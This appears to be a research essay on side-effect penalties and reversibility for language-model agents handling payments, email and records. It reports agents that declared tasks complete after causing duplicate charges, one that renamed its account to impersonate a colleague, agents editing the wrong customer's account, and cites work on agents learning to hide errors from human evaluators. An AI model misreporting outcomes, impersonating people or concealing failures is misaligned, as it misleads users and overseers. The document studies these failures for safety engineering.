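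Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability because the unreachability penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. With relative reachability, the penalty for a hundred is larger, but it is less than twice the penalty for one if the vases are independent. This is because the formula counts combinations of broken and intact vases. Breaking the first vase rules out half of all possible futures, and breaking each later vase rules out half of what is left.

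An attainable-utility penalty can avoid this if the designer picks the right auxiliary rewards. Suppose each message has its own reward, which the agent receives for as long as that message is unsent. Sending a message reduces the value of its own reward to zero and doesn't affect the others. Each message therefore lowers the total attainable value by the same amount, and the penalty for 300 messages is 300 times the penalty for one. If the designer also divides by what the agent can still attain, as Turner and colleagues do, the penalty per message rises from about 1/300 for the first to about 1 for the last.

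Random goals would not have this effect. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives every state a random number between 0 and 1. A patient agent can then attain the highest number among the states it can still reach. With M reachable states, that maximum averages M/(M + 1). For ten messages, M starts at 1,024. Sending the first message halves M but lowers the expected maximum by only about 0.001, while sending the last lowers it by about 0.17. The agent could therefore send most of its messages with almost no penalty. Proportional penalties depend on a designer who knew in advance that unsent messages were worth protecting. That comes close to writing a rule for every object in the building, which side-effect penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

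### What the formulas assume

Both penalties need four things that a gridworld supplies and an inbox does not:

1. a list of the possible states;
2. a transition model, meaning the probability of each next state after each action;
3. a simulator that can produce the baseline;
4. a way of doing nothing that does no harm.

Relative reachability depends most directly on a list of states, because it averages over all of them and needs a reachability value for every pair. With 300 messages there are about 2 × 10^90 states. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the exact formula is intractable beyond gridworlds, and suggest averaging over some representative states or giving the agent partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target. Both suggestions leave open where the states should come from when nobody can list them, as with the outside world. Attainable utility should scale better because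 it needs only one learned value function for each goal. That function still takes the true state as its input, although there is a variant of attainable utility defined on histories.

In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent built its transition model from experience. It initially assumed that no state leads to any other, and revised this whenever it saw a transition. Such an agent has to restore a file at least once before the penalty can treat edits as reversible. Learning this way is harmless in a grid, but an agent would have to experiment with emails to real people to learn which ones it could take back.

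The same experiments got their baseline from a perfect simulator of what happens when the agent does nothing. Turner and colleagues also tested a version with no simulator, which learns the value of doing nothing by trying it. That version can't run rollouts, so it misses delayed effects, and it failed the off-switch test.

The assumption about doing nothing can fail even in a simulation. An agent driving along a winding road will crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about a car on a highway, and regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem to be solved before anyone uses these penalties there. An agent that answers a company's support mail faces a milder version of this problem.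 If silence would lose the customer, a rude reply that also loses the customer may receive no penalty.

### Has anyone computed them for language-model agents?

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to compute either penalty in its original form for an agent built on a language model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites the research on reachability penalties and notes that people have considered the side effects of such agents mostly when evaluating them. The paper's system labels each tool by its effect. It classes sending an email as destructive, because the recipients will have read it, and requires the user to confirm before sending.

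In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) propose the penalty closest in form to attainable utility, but theirs adds up the differences between the scores that overseer models give to an action and to a cautious alternative.

Other methods compute some kind of reachability over states that people define by hand. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) reduces an agent's entire transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is inside a protected directory or has already made an irreversible call. An engineer chooses the facts, the types of tool call and the possible outcomes of each call. The method then estimates the transition probabilities from logs and calculates an upper bound on the chance that the agent ever enters an unsafe state. In the paper's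 tests, seven controllers produced no unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes. But the engineer also has to specify in advance which states are unsafe, whereas relative reachability was meant to work without such a list. The method also assumes that the agent can always stop safely and hand over to a human.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system related to the unreachability measure. It uses human-written notes about each tool to score each tool call from 0 to 1 for how well the agent could reverse it, and blocks calls that score below 0.8. A sequence of calls gets the score of its weakest step, so a sequence with one irreversible step scores 0, the same as a sequence with fifty. Every call labelled as having an external side effect automatically scores 0, which would prevent an email agent from doing its job. On simulated customer-service tasks, the system raised the average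 task reward in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain, and stronger models often did worse with it. Kang and colleagues warn that task reward does not directly measure prevented harm.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures how much influence an agent has over its environment and uses the result to assess agents, not to penalize them. Turning this measure into a penalty would not be straightforward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could replace the sushi on the belt with a vase and have exactly as much influence as before, so a penalty for lost influence would miss the destroyed sushi.

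Language models might be able to supply some of the missing parts. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, note that reachability and attainable-utility penalties require a model of states, actions and next states, and test whether five language models can write one from a description. For nine simple games with a known correct model, 134 of 135 attempts ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 of those matched the reference exactly. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since splitting one state into two or merging two into one can change the result of the comparison. But even an otherwise harmless split can change an action's relative reachability penalty, as the nine wordings of the message did.

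Simulating the baseline may be harder still. *GlobeBench* (2026) tested 20 models as text-based simulators. On the 32 questions about how side effects spread, the models were right 38% of the time. All 20 did worse on actions that changed something not named in the action than on actions that changed nothing.

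## Can an agent find out what its action did?

The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both take the true state of the world as input. An agent working outside a sandbox has to find out that state first, and it can fail even when its action is a simple payment.

### One timeout, three worlds

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to pay an invoice, and the connection times out. The request may have been lost before it reached the service, leaving the invoice unpaid. The service may have paid the invoice, but its reply was lost. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the payment will go through in a few minutes. According to *Advanced error handling*, the payment company Stripe's advice to programmers, reconnecting doesn't reveal whether the original request succeeded. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and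 Rana, 2026) distinguishes the *response channel*, what the agent sees, from the *effect channel*, what happened on the server. A timeout shows that the response channel failed, but it doesn't show what happened in the effect channel.

The obvious next step is a *read-back*, a query by which the agent checks whether its earlier action took effect. Here the agent could ask for a list of recent payments. If the payment is on the list, the matter is settled. If it isn't, much less is settled than one might think, because many services take seconds or minutes to show new records in their lists. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, point out that an empty answer fits three different worlds, and work out how many times the action happens in each. Applied to the invoice, their scoring comes out like this:

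| What the agent does next | Request never ran | Request still on its way | Request ran, list is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the request again | 1 payment | 2 payments | 2 payments |
| Leaves it alone | 0 payments | 1 payment | 1 payment |
| Sends it again with the original idempotency key | 1 payment | 1 payment | 1 payment |

Without a key, the agent has no choice that is right in all three worlds. It may still get the right result by luck, so Liu and colleagues also score whether the evidence justified the retry. They count an unprotected retry as justified only if, in every world that fits the evidence, no payment has been made and none could still go through.

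### Why checking is not enough

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) defines two possible outcomes as observation-equivalent for a given response if both would produce that response with the same probability, and if every check the agent makes before the effect becomes visible returns the same result under both. If the payment went through and the list is always up to date, the equivalence ends when the agent first reads the list back. If the request is still on its way, the equivalence lasts at least until the request arrives.

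Li then proves that no policy relying on checks alone can guarantee exactly one payment. The proof compares a world in which the request never runs with a world in which it runs after a delay δ. The service doesn't accept keys, and its list of payments lags by a time λ. The proof considers any policy that acts only on what the agent observes and that, in the first world, is certain to get the invoice paid within a time T of the timeout.

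1. In the first world, only a second request can pay the invoice. The policy must therefore send one, at some moment no later than T.
2. In the second world, every read-back comes back empty until the original payment has gone through and appeared on the list, which takes δ + λ.
3. If δ is longer than T + λ, the agent has seen exactly the same things in both worlds by the time it sends the second request. Since it acts only on what it has seen, it sends that request in the second world too.
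4. The original request then goes through as well, and the payee receives the money twice.

If the policy always finishes within ten minutes and the list lags by two, any delay of more than twelve minutes leads to a double payment. Somewhat shorter delays would also cause one, because the lag hides the first payment for a while after it goes through. Choosing at random doesn't prevent this, since the policy is equally likely to pay again in both worlds. A more capable model doesn't prevent it either, because the proof assumes nothing about how the policy chooses.

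The agent can avoid paying twice by never sending a second request, but then the invoice stays unpaid if the first request didn't go through. Asking a human who can look inside the payment service is often the best option, if such a person exists.

### Delayed read-backs and idempotency keys

If the agent knows the longest a request can take to arrive, it can wait that long, plus the time the list takes to update, before checking. If the list is then empty, the payment never happened and a retry is safe. But few services document such a limit, and Li found none in the tools the experiment used.

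An *idempotency key* removes the problem without any waiting. It is a label, usually a long random string, that the agent sends with its request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that once a request starts to run, the service stores its result under the key. If another request arrives with the same key and the same details, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again. If the details differ, it returns an error, so an agent can't accidentally reuse a key for another invoice.

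Li proves that keys suffice. The original request, any late copy of it and every retry carry the same key, so at most one of them can take effect. If the agent keeps retrying until it gets an acknowledgement, at least one of them does. The agent therefore doesn't need to know what happened to the original request, because retrying is right in every case.

The guarantee has limits. For the older version of its interface, Stripe promises to keep keys for only 24 hours, and a request that reuses a deleted key can make a new payment. Stripe therefore advises programmers to stop retrying after 24 hours, with the old key or a new one, and to investigate what happened. The agent also has to remember the key, which may be difficult if its operator has restored it to an earlier checkpoint, and it has to use the right one. Liu and colleagues gave models a valid key and displayed an invalid one beside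 it. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, used the valid key every time.

Many services don't accept idempotency keys at all. Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other programs. A tool can carry a label indicating that repeated calls are harmless, but software must treat the label as an untrusted hint unless it comes from a trusted server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the July revision of the standard, if the connection breaks before the full reply arrives, the agent's software must send the request again under a new request ID (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Because this ID changes with every attempt, it can't serve as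 an idempotency key, so a tool that needs protection against duplicates must require a separate key.

### What agents did in LIMBO

Li tested how agents cope with faulty calls in LIMBO, a simulation of six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents got ordinary office jobs, such as announcing a new release on two platforms and emailing a summary to the team. The simulation then made one of their calls go wrong in one of twelve ways. Some faults were unambiguous, such as a message that the service was down. Others looked identical to the agent but had different hidden outcomes. A ledger that the agents couldn't see recorded every effect that occurred, and the grader counted a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it. The study covered nine models and 25,930 episodes.

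In the main experiment, only the billing service and one social platform accepted keys. The rates below are the share of episodes with a duplicate, for six frontier models together and for two weaker ones.

| What really happened | What the agent saw | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the acknowledgement was missing | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action took effect, but the server reported a failure | Error 500 | 8% | 47% |
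| The action took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

Li decided when faults occurred, so these rates show how often agents duplicate actions after a fault, not in ordinary use. The contrast between the rows is more useful. The frontier models had learned to check before retrying, which almost eliminated duplicates when a check could show whether the action had gone through, but failed when the request was still on its way. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It looked for the post in the list of recent posts, didn't find it, and posted again. It then checked the list once more, opened a ticket, emailed the team and reported the job as completed, all before the original post appeared.

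Double delivery is even worse because nothing prompts the agent to check. All the models had nearly the same rate, presumably because the remaining quarter of the actions either accepted keys or were harmless to repeat.

A check that can't detect late effects may be worse than no check. Frontier models duplicated 13% of actions that they had no way to read back, compared with 28% of those they could check against an up-to-date list. With nothing to check, they usually asked the simulated human operator, who could see what had happened. Li also tried a protective software layer that told the agent it would verify any repeated action, but this layer couldn't detect requests still in transit either. After a late request, it raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate from 50% to 71%, because the model relied on the layer and asked the operator less often.

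Waiting worked well when the delay was short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of episodes exactly right. When Li instead drew the delays at random from between 40 seconds and two hours, software that waited five minutes got 67% exactly right, and software that waited an hour got 84%. These figures depend on the range, but no waiting time covers delays longer than itself.

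Finally, Li let every action that wasn't already safe to repeat accept a key. Agents attached one in 98% of episodes without special instruction, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of late requests that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had made up a new key for the retry, in one case by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

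In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained a duplicate. In 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. These reports were not necessarily dishonest, since an agent whose request arrived twice had seen only a success message. But a user reading such a report has no reason to look for a second charge.

### The wrong customer

An agent can also receive a quick, truthful reply and still not know what it has done. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, modified tau-bench, a standard test in which agents handle customer service for an online shop. The shop's lookup tool takes a name and a zip code and returns the first matching customer. In the original test, no two customers share both. The researchers added another customer with the same name and zip code as the one making the request, and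 placed the added customer first in the database.

Thirteen models each attempted 87 tasks. In about a quarter of the conversations, the agent changed the second customer's records or used that person's payment method, for example by cancelling one of their orders. Two newer models also wrote to the wrong account, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 Sol in 7 of 40. The thirteen models made no such mistakes when the second customer came later in the database.

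A read-back would not catch this mistake, because the agent meant to cancel an order in the account it had found, and the check would confirm that it had. The wrong account contained none of the orders the user was asking about, and some agents did question the account before changing it. But agents made most of the wrong changes without questioning the account first.

Zhao and colleagues prove a result that resembles Li's. If everything the agent is allowed to read looks the same whether one record matches or two, its chance of acting before it asks a question is also the same. Any extra check that relies only on the transcript, such as a line in the prompt or a second program that approves actions, lowers that chance equally in both cases. In separate tests, the researchers added a prompt line telling agents to ask if more than one record matched. This made most models much less likely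 to act even when only one record matched. When the lookup hid the second record, each model's rate of acting with two matching records was within 9 points of its rate with one.

In those tests, a small change to the tool made a large difference. When a search returned one record but stated that two matched, the newest models always opened the second record and never went ahead without asking. For the shop, the best remedy was a lookup that required the customer's street whenever several people matched, and returned an account only if the street was right. Agents completed 66.5% of tasks with it, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. They never touched the wrong account, which the design guarantees as long as the user knows the street and tells the truth. Listing every match worked less well, because agents then revealed the other customer's details in roughly a third of conversations.

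The experiment doesn't show how common the problem is. Only four of the 418 lookup tools the researchers surveyed clearly returned just the first of several possible matches, and three of those four belonged to benchmarks.

### What this does to a penalty

A penalty that depends only on the agent's own record, meaning everything the agent did and saw, must give the same score to any two outcomes that leave the same record. This holds for every formula, including one that a very capable model works out.

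In the payment example, suppose the agent sees a timeout and an empty list, sends the request again without a key, and gets a success message. The penalty for duplication should be 0 if the first request never ran, and some amount d if it arrives late and causes a second payment. The formula must give the same number x in both cases, which is too high by x in the first case and too low by d − x in the second. These errors add to d, so at least one is d/2 or more. Setting x to an average based on the agent's beliefs about which case occurred may be a sensible compromise, but it can't make both penalties correct.

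The designer could wait for more evidence, such as next week's bank statement, before calculating the penalty. But, as when the agent waits, the penalty will miss any effect that becomes visible after the date the designer picks.

In a simulation such as LIMBO, a penalty based on the hidden ledger would give the two worlds different scores. The agent wouldn't know which world it was in, so it still couldn't behave differently in them, but it could learn to prefer actions that are safe in both, such as attaching a key or asking the operator. This seems a good use for a penalty in training, but it depends on the simulation having the same kinds of hidden faults as the real services, and it offers no way to score the agent once it deals with a real bank.

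### Effects that no interface reports

The payment and the wrong customer are relatively hopeful cases because a computer somewhere holds the missing fact, and its owner could expose it. Li recommends that every tool that changes something offer a way to query the status of a request and document how long requests can take, and that every tool whose actions aren't safe to repeat accept a key. Services that did this would make many unseen effects visible, and a penalty could then take them into account.

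A reader's reaction to an email is different because no computer stores it. Read receipts are weak evidence of it, and the other receipts defined by Hansen and Melnikov are even weaker. A "deleted" receipt doesn't show whether the recipient saw the message first, and a mailbox with no human user can produce a "processed" receipt. Even a receipt that recorded how long the message was on the screen wouldn't show whether the reader now distrusts the company.

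Keys don't work on people either. A mail service could use one to stop a duplicate email before it reaches the inbox, but if both copies arrive, the reader can't merge them into one. A read-back is harmless when the agent queries a database, since Mansoor and colleagues' checks only observe the state and can be repeated freely. The only comparable check on a person is to ask them, which is another external effect, such as a second email asking a customer whether the first was annoying.

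## Can an external effect be undone?

An agent may be unable to undo an action outside its sandbox, even if it knows exactly what it did. Computer scientists faced this problem long before AI agents existed, when they designed programs that could survive a crash.

### The output commit problem

A program that runs for days can save checkpoints, so that after a crash it restarts from the latest one and repeats only the work done since. This is harder when several programs exchange messages. Suppose program A sends program B a message, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint it saved before sending. B then holds a message that A has no record of sending. No run without a crash could produce that combination, so B must also go back to a point before the message arrived. If B has sent messages in the meantime, their recipients must go back too. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of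 Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, call this the domino effect, because it can push every program back to the beginning.

When programs roll back to an earlier state, the outside world can't go back with them. A printer can't take a character off the page, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has handed to a customer. According to the 2002 survey, a system must therefore make sure, before it sends output to the outside world, that it can recover the state from which it sent the output, whatever fails later. This is called the *output commit problem*. Solving it doesn't undo the output, but it keeps the program's own state consistent with having sent it.

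One solution is to save a checkpoint before every output, which is slow. Another is to log each unpredictable event, such as the arrival of a message, in order. After a crash, the program starts from an older checkpoint and uses the log to repeat its steps exactly until it is back where it was when it sent the output. Inputs need similar care, because a customer who typed a number before the crash may not be there to type it again.

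Agents have difficulty repeating a request exactly. *ACRFence* points out that a language model that returns to a checkpoint writes its next request again, and rounding differences in the hardware can change the text even with the randomness setting at zero. In one experiment, an agent made a transfer through a simulated bank and then went back to a checkpoint before the transfer. In all ten trials, the bank carried out a second transfer because the model had generated a new reference number. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. A developer could log the model's original request and reuse it, but people often rewind an agent because they want it to try something different.

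### A restored agent in a world that has moved on

In the model by Wu and colleagues, a checkpoint may cover only some parts of an agent, such as its conversation but not its files. After a restore at time t, the agent continues from

(saved state of the parts the checkpoint covers; recovered state of the other parts; outside world at time t)

Restoring an agent's state without restoring the outside world can cause problems other than repeated actions. Suppose an agent requests a new access credential from a cloud provider and crashes before recording the credential's identifier. After the restore, it requests a second credential and manages only that one. The first still works, but nobody is tracking it. Similarly, if a checkpoint includes a list of employees who may receive confidential documents and one of them then leaves the company, a restore brings back the old list, and the agent's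 next mailing goes to a former employee.

A developer might try to avoid such problems by choosing whether the agent records an action as done before or after carrying it out. Wu and colleagues tested both orders in 96 workflows, interrupting each one between the two steps and letting the agent resume from its latest checkpoint. They counted a failure if the agent repeated an action that had already taken effect or skipped one that had never happened.

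| Action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when recording first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| All | 96 | 90 | 93 |

If the agent pays the invoice and crashes before recording the payment, the restored agent has no record of it and pays again. If it records the payment first and crashes before paying, the restored agent finds a record of a payment it never made, and the invoice stays unpaid. Both failures are possible because the payment and the record sit in separate systems, and a crash can always fall between them. If the agent saved an idempotency key before paying, the restored agent could safely retry the payment with that key, as it can after a timeout.

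The failure rates of 94% and 97% don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, since the researchers caused an interruption at the worst moment every time. In a broader test of 1,735 benchmark runs, they found an external effect missing from the restored agent's records in only 40 runs, or 2.3%. They attribute the low figure to how few of the tasks had lasting effects on external services.

Restoring the agent is often not enough even when nothing irreversible has happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A language model made these judgements, and most of the tasks were research questions, so the figures are weak evidence about external effects. In one example that does involve external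 effects, an agent in a simulated software company needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for an answer. Restoring the agent would have ended the wait, but the account would have kept its new name and the wrong colleague would still have had the message.

### Making amends instead

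When a system can't restore the earlier situation, it can try compensation, an idea that comes from databases. A database transaction normally takes effect completely or not at all. The database ensures this by holding the data involved until the transaction ends, so if that takes hours, other users who need the data have to wait. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect immediately, and other users' transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that it will either finish the whole sequence or run compensating transactions to amend what was done.

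Suppose a saga books a car, then a flight, then a hotel. If the hotel is full, the system cancels the flight and then the car. As the blog post *fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas* explains, cancelling reverses the meaning of a booking but doesn't necessarily return the database to its original state. This is because sagas let other people act between the steps, which is also what made them attractive. While the agent held the last seat on the flight, another traveller may have seen that it was full and bought a train ticket, and freeing the seat later doesn't put that traveller on the plane.

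How closely compensation restores the original state depends on the action. Documentation from AxonOps, a company that makes database tools, gives several examples. Releasing five reserved items makes them available again. Refunding $100 creates a refund record but leaves the original charge in place. Cancelling a shipment may fail if the goods have left, and the only way to compensate for an email is to send another one.

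*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to planning by several agents. It saves the inputs, outputs and reasoning of each step so it can later work out what to reverse, even if the agent that took the step is no longer available. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on prompting a language model to find the right compensating action and its inputs, and that the model may make them up. This objection seems serious outside the sandbox, where a refund to an invented account would itself need to be compensated. Kang and colleagues describe another system, STRATUS, whose undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken so far, so it at least has a record of what there is to undo.

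These designs differ in how much they are meant to undo. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) define a unit of agent work whose effects the system rolls back or compensates if the work fails, so that no invalid side effects remain, though elsewhere they limit this to recoverable effects. In their experiments, which used 104 data-analysis tasks, the agent could discard a failed step along with its files, so they did not test compensation outside the sandbox. *Cordon* (2026) offers rollback only for local state and leaves external effects that have left the sandbox to audit or compensation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires an inverse for every external operation that the system might have to roll back, but acknowledges that a sent email has none.

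Proposals also differ on whether compensation needs separate permission. In the five-plane architecture, a policy that authorises an action under some condition implicitly authorises its compensation if the condition stops holding. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats any compensation as a new operation that needs its own authorisation. Implicit permission lets an agent correct a mistake quickly, but compensation can hurt people too. If a supplier has already cut the wood for 50 desks, cancelling the order may do more harm than accepting desks that nobody needs, and the person who approved the order never considered that question.

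Few agent systems offer any of this. The survey by Ding and colleagues found rollback in 27 of 435 works, but it counted three different abilities as rollback: reverting the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing a committed external effect such as a payment. The third is the rarest. The count is also rough. When a second person coded a sample of the works, the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as having rollback. It is safer to conclude that rollback is less common than retrieving stored information, which 269 of the works dealt with. The survey found no work that reported how often recovery succeeds or what resources it requires.

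Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 79% of business respondents said they had reversed agents' actions. Kore.ai, which sells agent software, commissioned the survey, and the figure doesn't distinguish between restoring a file and apologising to a customer.

### What email, posts and payments allow

In practice, the chance of reversing an action depends on rules set by mail providers, platforms and payment systems.

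| Action | Who can reverse it | Until when | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email sent from Gmail's own interface | The sender, with Undo Send | 5 to 30 seconds, depending on the settings | Nothing outside the sender's account |
| Outlook email within one organisation | The sender, with a recall request | Depends on the organisation's settings | Whatever the recipient has already read |
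| Public post | The author or the platform | Any time, but only for the original | Other people's copies and memories |
| Card payment that has not yet settled | The merchant, by cancelling it | Often the same day | Possibly a temporary hold on the customer's money |
| Settled card payment | The merchant, with a refund, or the customer's bank, with a chargeback | Often about 120 days for a chargeback | Two transactions, and usually some fees |
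| Consumer direct debit in the euro payments area | The payer, through their bank | Eight weeks, without giving a reason | Two transactions, and possibly an unpaid bill |
| Fedwire transfer | Only the recipient's side, by sending the money back | No right of reversal after settlement | Two transfers, if the money comes back at all |
| Bitcoin payment | Only the recipient, with a new payment | No right of reversal once confirmed | Two payments in a permanent public record |

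Gmail's Undo Send works by delaying each message, so the sender cancels an email that hasn't gone out yet. Gmail displays "Message sent" during this delay, while the Undo button still works. The agent that thanked Rob Pike took that notice as evidence that its email had gone out, when it could probably still have cancelled the email. An agent that sends mail directly through a program gets no such delay unless a developer adds one. Delaying actions is a useful precaution, but it can't undo an email that has already gone out.

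Deleting a post works only for copies that the author or the platform controls. On Mastodon, a social network of thousands of independent servers, when an author deletes a post, the author's server sends the others a request to delete their copies. Under ActivityPub, the protocol they use, those servers are supposed to comply, but the protocol can't force them to. The same limit applies to published software. Taking down the harmful package that Claude Mythos 5 had released could not reverse its effects on the systems that had already run it.

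A refund and a chargeback both return the customer's money. The merchant decides whether to give a refund. For a chargeback, the customer complains to their bank, which takes the money back through the card network if the complaint fits a permitted reason, such as fraud or goods that never arrived, though the merchant can contest the chargeback. A customer's agent that bought the wrong chair by mistake would normally have no grounds for a chargeback and would have to ask the merchant for a refund.

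Fedwire, the US central bank's system for large transfers, is designed to make payments final. A seller who receives one can hand over a building the same afternoon without worrying that the payment will be reversed. The sender's bank can ask for a mistaken payment back, but the recipient may refuse. Making payments easier to reverse would make them safer for the payer but shift some of the risk to the payee.

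### Does a refund lead back to the start?

In classical planning, a branch of AI research, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. Whether a refundable payment counts as reversible depends on what the designer includes in the state.

Suppose an agent can pay an invoice, and the payee always returns the money on request. If the state records only balances, there are two possible states, one with the money in the agent's account and one with the money in the payee's. If it records transactions, there are at least three: no payment, a payment, and a payment followed by a refund. With γ = 1 and the stepwise baseline, relative reachability gives these penalties:

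| | State records balances | State records transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable before the payment | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Reachable after the payment | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Reachable after the refund | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Penalty for the payment | 0 | 1/3 |
| Additional penalty for the refund | 0 | 1/3 |

If the state is described by account balances, the agent receives no penalty for paying the wrong supplier, because it could get the money back. This holds even if it never asks for a refund, so the penalty gives it no reason to ask. If the state is described by transactions, the agent can't return to the starting state once it pays, and a refund adds a second entry that it can't remove either. An agent that corrects its mistake receives a total penalty of 2/3, while one that leaves the money with the wrong supplier receives 1/3, so the penalty discourages asking for a refund. Allowing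 a longer record would make these fractions smaller, but the refund would still add as much to the penalty as the payment does.

The state could also include what people have learned. Suppose an agent pays one employee's salary to a colleague by mistake. The colleague returns the money the same day, and an accountant might be able to delete both entries. But the colleague now knows what the other employee earns, and nothing the agent does can change that, so under this description, too, the agent can never return to the starting state.

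Whether a designer should describe the state by balances or by transactions depends on the purpose. Balances are probably enough if a company moves $500 between two of its own accounts and back again, since one dollar is as good as another and nobody else is involved. They are not enough if the payment changes what happens later. For example, a supplier that has had to return one payment may insist on stricter terms next time. Two situations with identical balances would then lead to different futures, which a Markov decision process doesn't allow if its states record only balances, so reachability values calculated from balances would be wrong. For the same reason, a designer needs transactions whenever fees, taxes or future disputes depend on them.

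This test gives the designer a minimum. It doesn't settle the salary case, because the other employee could reasonably object to the colleague knowing the figure even if the colleague never mentions it or acts on it. Including every trace in the state doesn't work either, because almost any request to a website adds a line to a server's log. The simple unreachability penalty would then be 1 for both reading a web page and emptying a bank account. The designer could give partial credit for reaching a state that resembles the start, but would then have to decide how much a refunded payment resembles no payment. That decision depends on which leftover effects matter to the people affected, and the formula can't determine that.

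### Deadlines and consent

Now suppose the payee agrees to the refund with probability q, rather than always. In the description with balances, the reachability of the starting state is then q, and the penalty for the payment is (1 − q)/2. This probability is likely to fall with time. For example, it might be 0.9 on the day of the payment, 0.5 a month later, when the payee has spent some of the money, and 0 after a year.

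The state now has to include how much time has passed, since the same balances give different chances of recovering the money on different days. Even then, the stepwise baseline misses most of the loss. On the day of the payment, the agent's best policy is to ask for the money back immediately, so the penalty is only 0.05. If the agent then does nothing for a year, its chance of recovering the money falls to zero, but this adds nothing to the penalty, just as with the email scheduled for the next morning. The final loss of reachability is 0.5, ten times the penalty. An email in Gmail's 30-second delay escapes the penalty in the same way.

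The plain inaction baseline would register the growing loss, but it would also encourage offsetting, which here means asking an honest supplier for the money back. An inaction rollout avoids both problems if it extends beyond the deadline. That means simulating half a minute for Gmail, but perhaps four months for a card payment, including what the customer and the bank would do. Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.996 in their experiments, so each step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. If each step lasts an hour, a loss that becomes final after 120 days gets a weight of about 0.00001.

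Consent also makes the result depend on whose agent it is. A shop's agent that has charged a customer twice can usually issue a refund by itself, but a customer's agent that has paid a shop twice has to persuade the shop to return the money. The same sum has moved between the same two accounts, yet the shop's agent can restore the starting balances with near certainty and the customer's agent only with probability q.

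The formula treats the other party's answer as a fact about the environment, which can affect whom the agent chooses to deal with. Suppose one supplier refunds any customer who complains because it needs their business, while another holds customers to its contract. Paying the first supplier has the lower penalty, so an agent trying to keep its options open would prefer suppliers that are too dependent on its business to refuse a refund.

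## Can the penalty be defined on observations, histories or beliefs?

Whether a refund undoes a payment depends on what the designer includes in the state, and an agent working outside its sandbox often doesn't know the state. But it knows what it has seen and done, and it can estimate how likely each possible state is. A designer could therefore try to calculate the penalty from the agent's observations, its history or its beliefs about the state.

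### What the agent can still see

The simplest change is to keep relative reachability but replace each state with what the agent would see in it. Take the agent that can edit a file, restore it, and send one message that it can't unsend. If it can see the file but not whether the message has been sent, there are only two possible observations, the original file and the edited one. The agent can reach both before and after sending the message, so the penalty for sending it is 0, compared with 0.5 when the full state was the input.

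A visible Sent folder helps only if the agent can't delete entries from it. With the folder there are four possible observations, because the file is original or edited and the folder is empty or shows the message. If the entry is permanent, sending makes the two observations with an empty folder unreachable, and the penalty is 0.5 again. If the agent can delete the entry, it can still reach all four observations after sending, so sending incurs no penalty. Deleting the entry then incurs a penalty of 0.5, because the agent has no second message to send. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from deleting the entry but not from sending the message.

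In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a related result about training on human feedback, where people compare samples of an agent's behaviour and an algorithm infers a reward from their choices. In their example, an agent that installs software can redirect error messages out of sight. A screen without errors could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it left the system alone. If the people comparing samples interpret such screens optimistically, the agent learns to hide errors.

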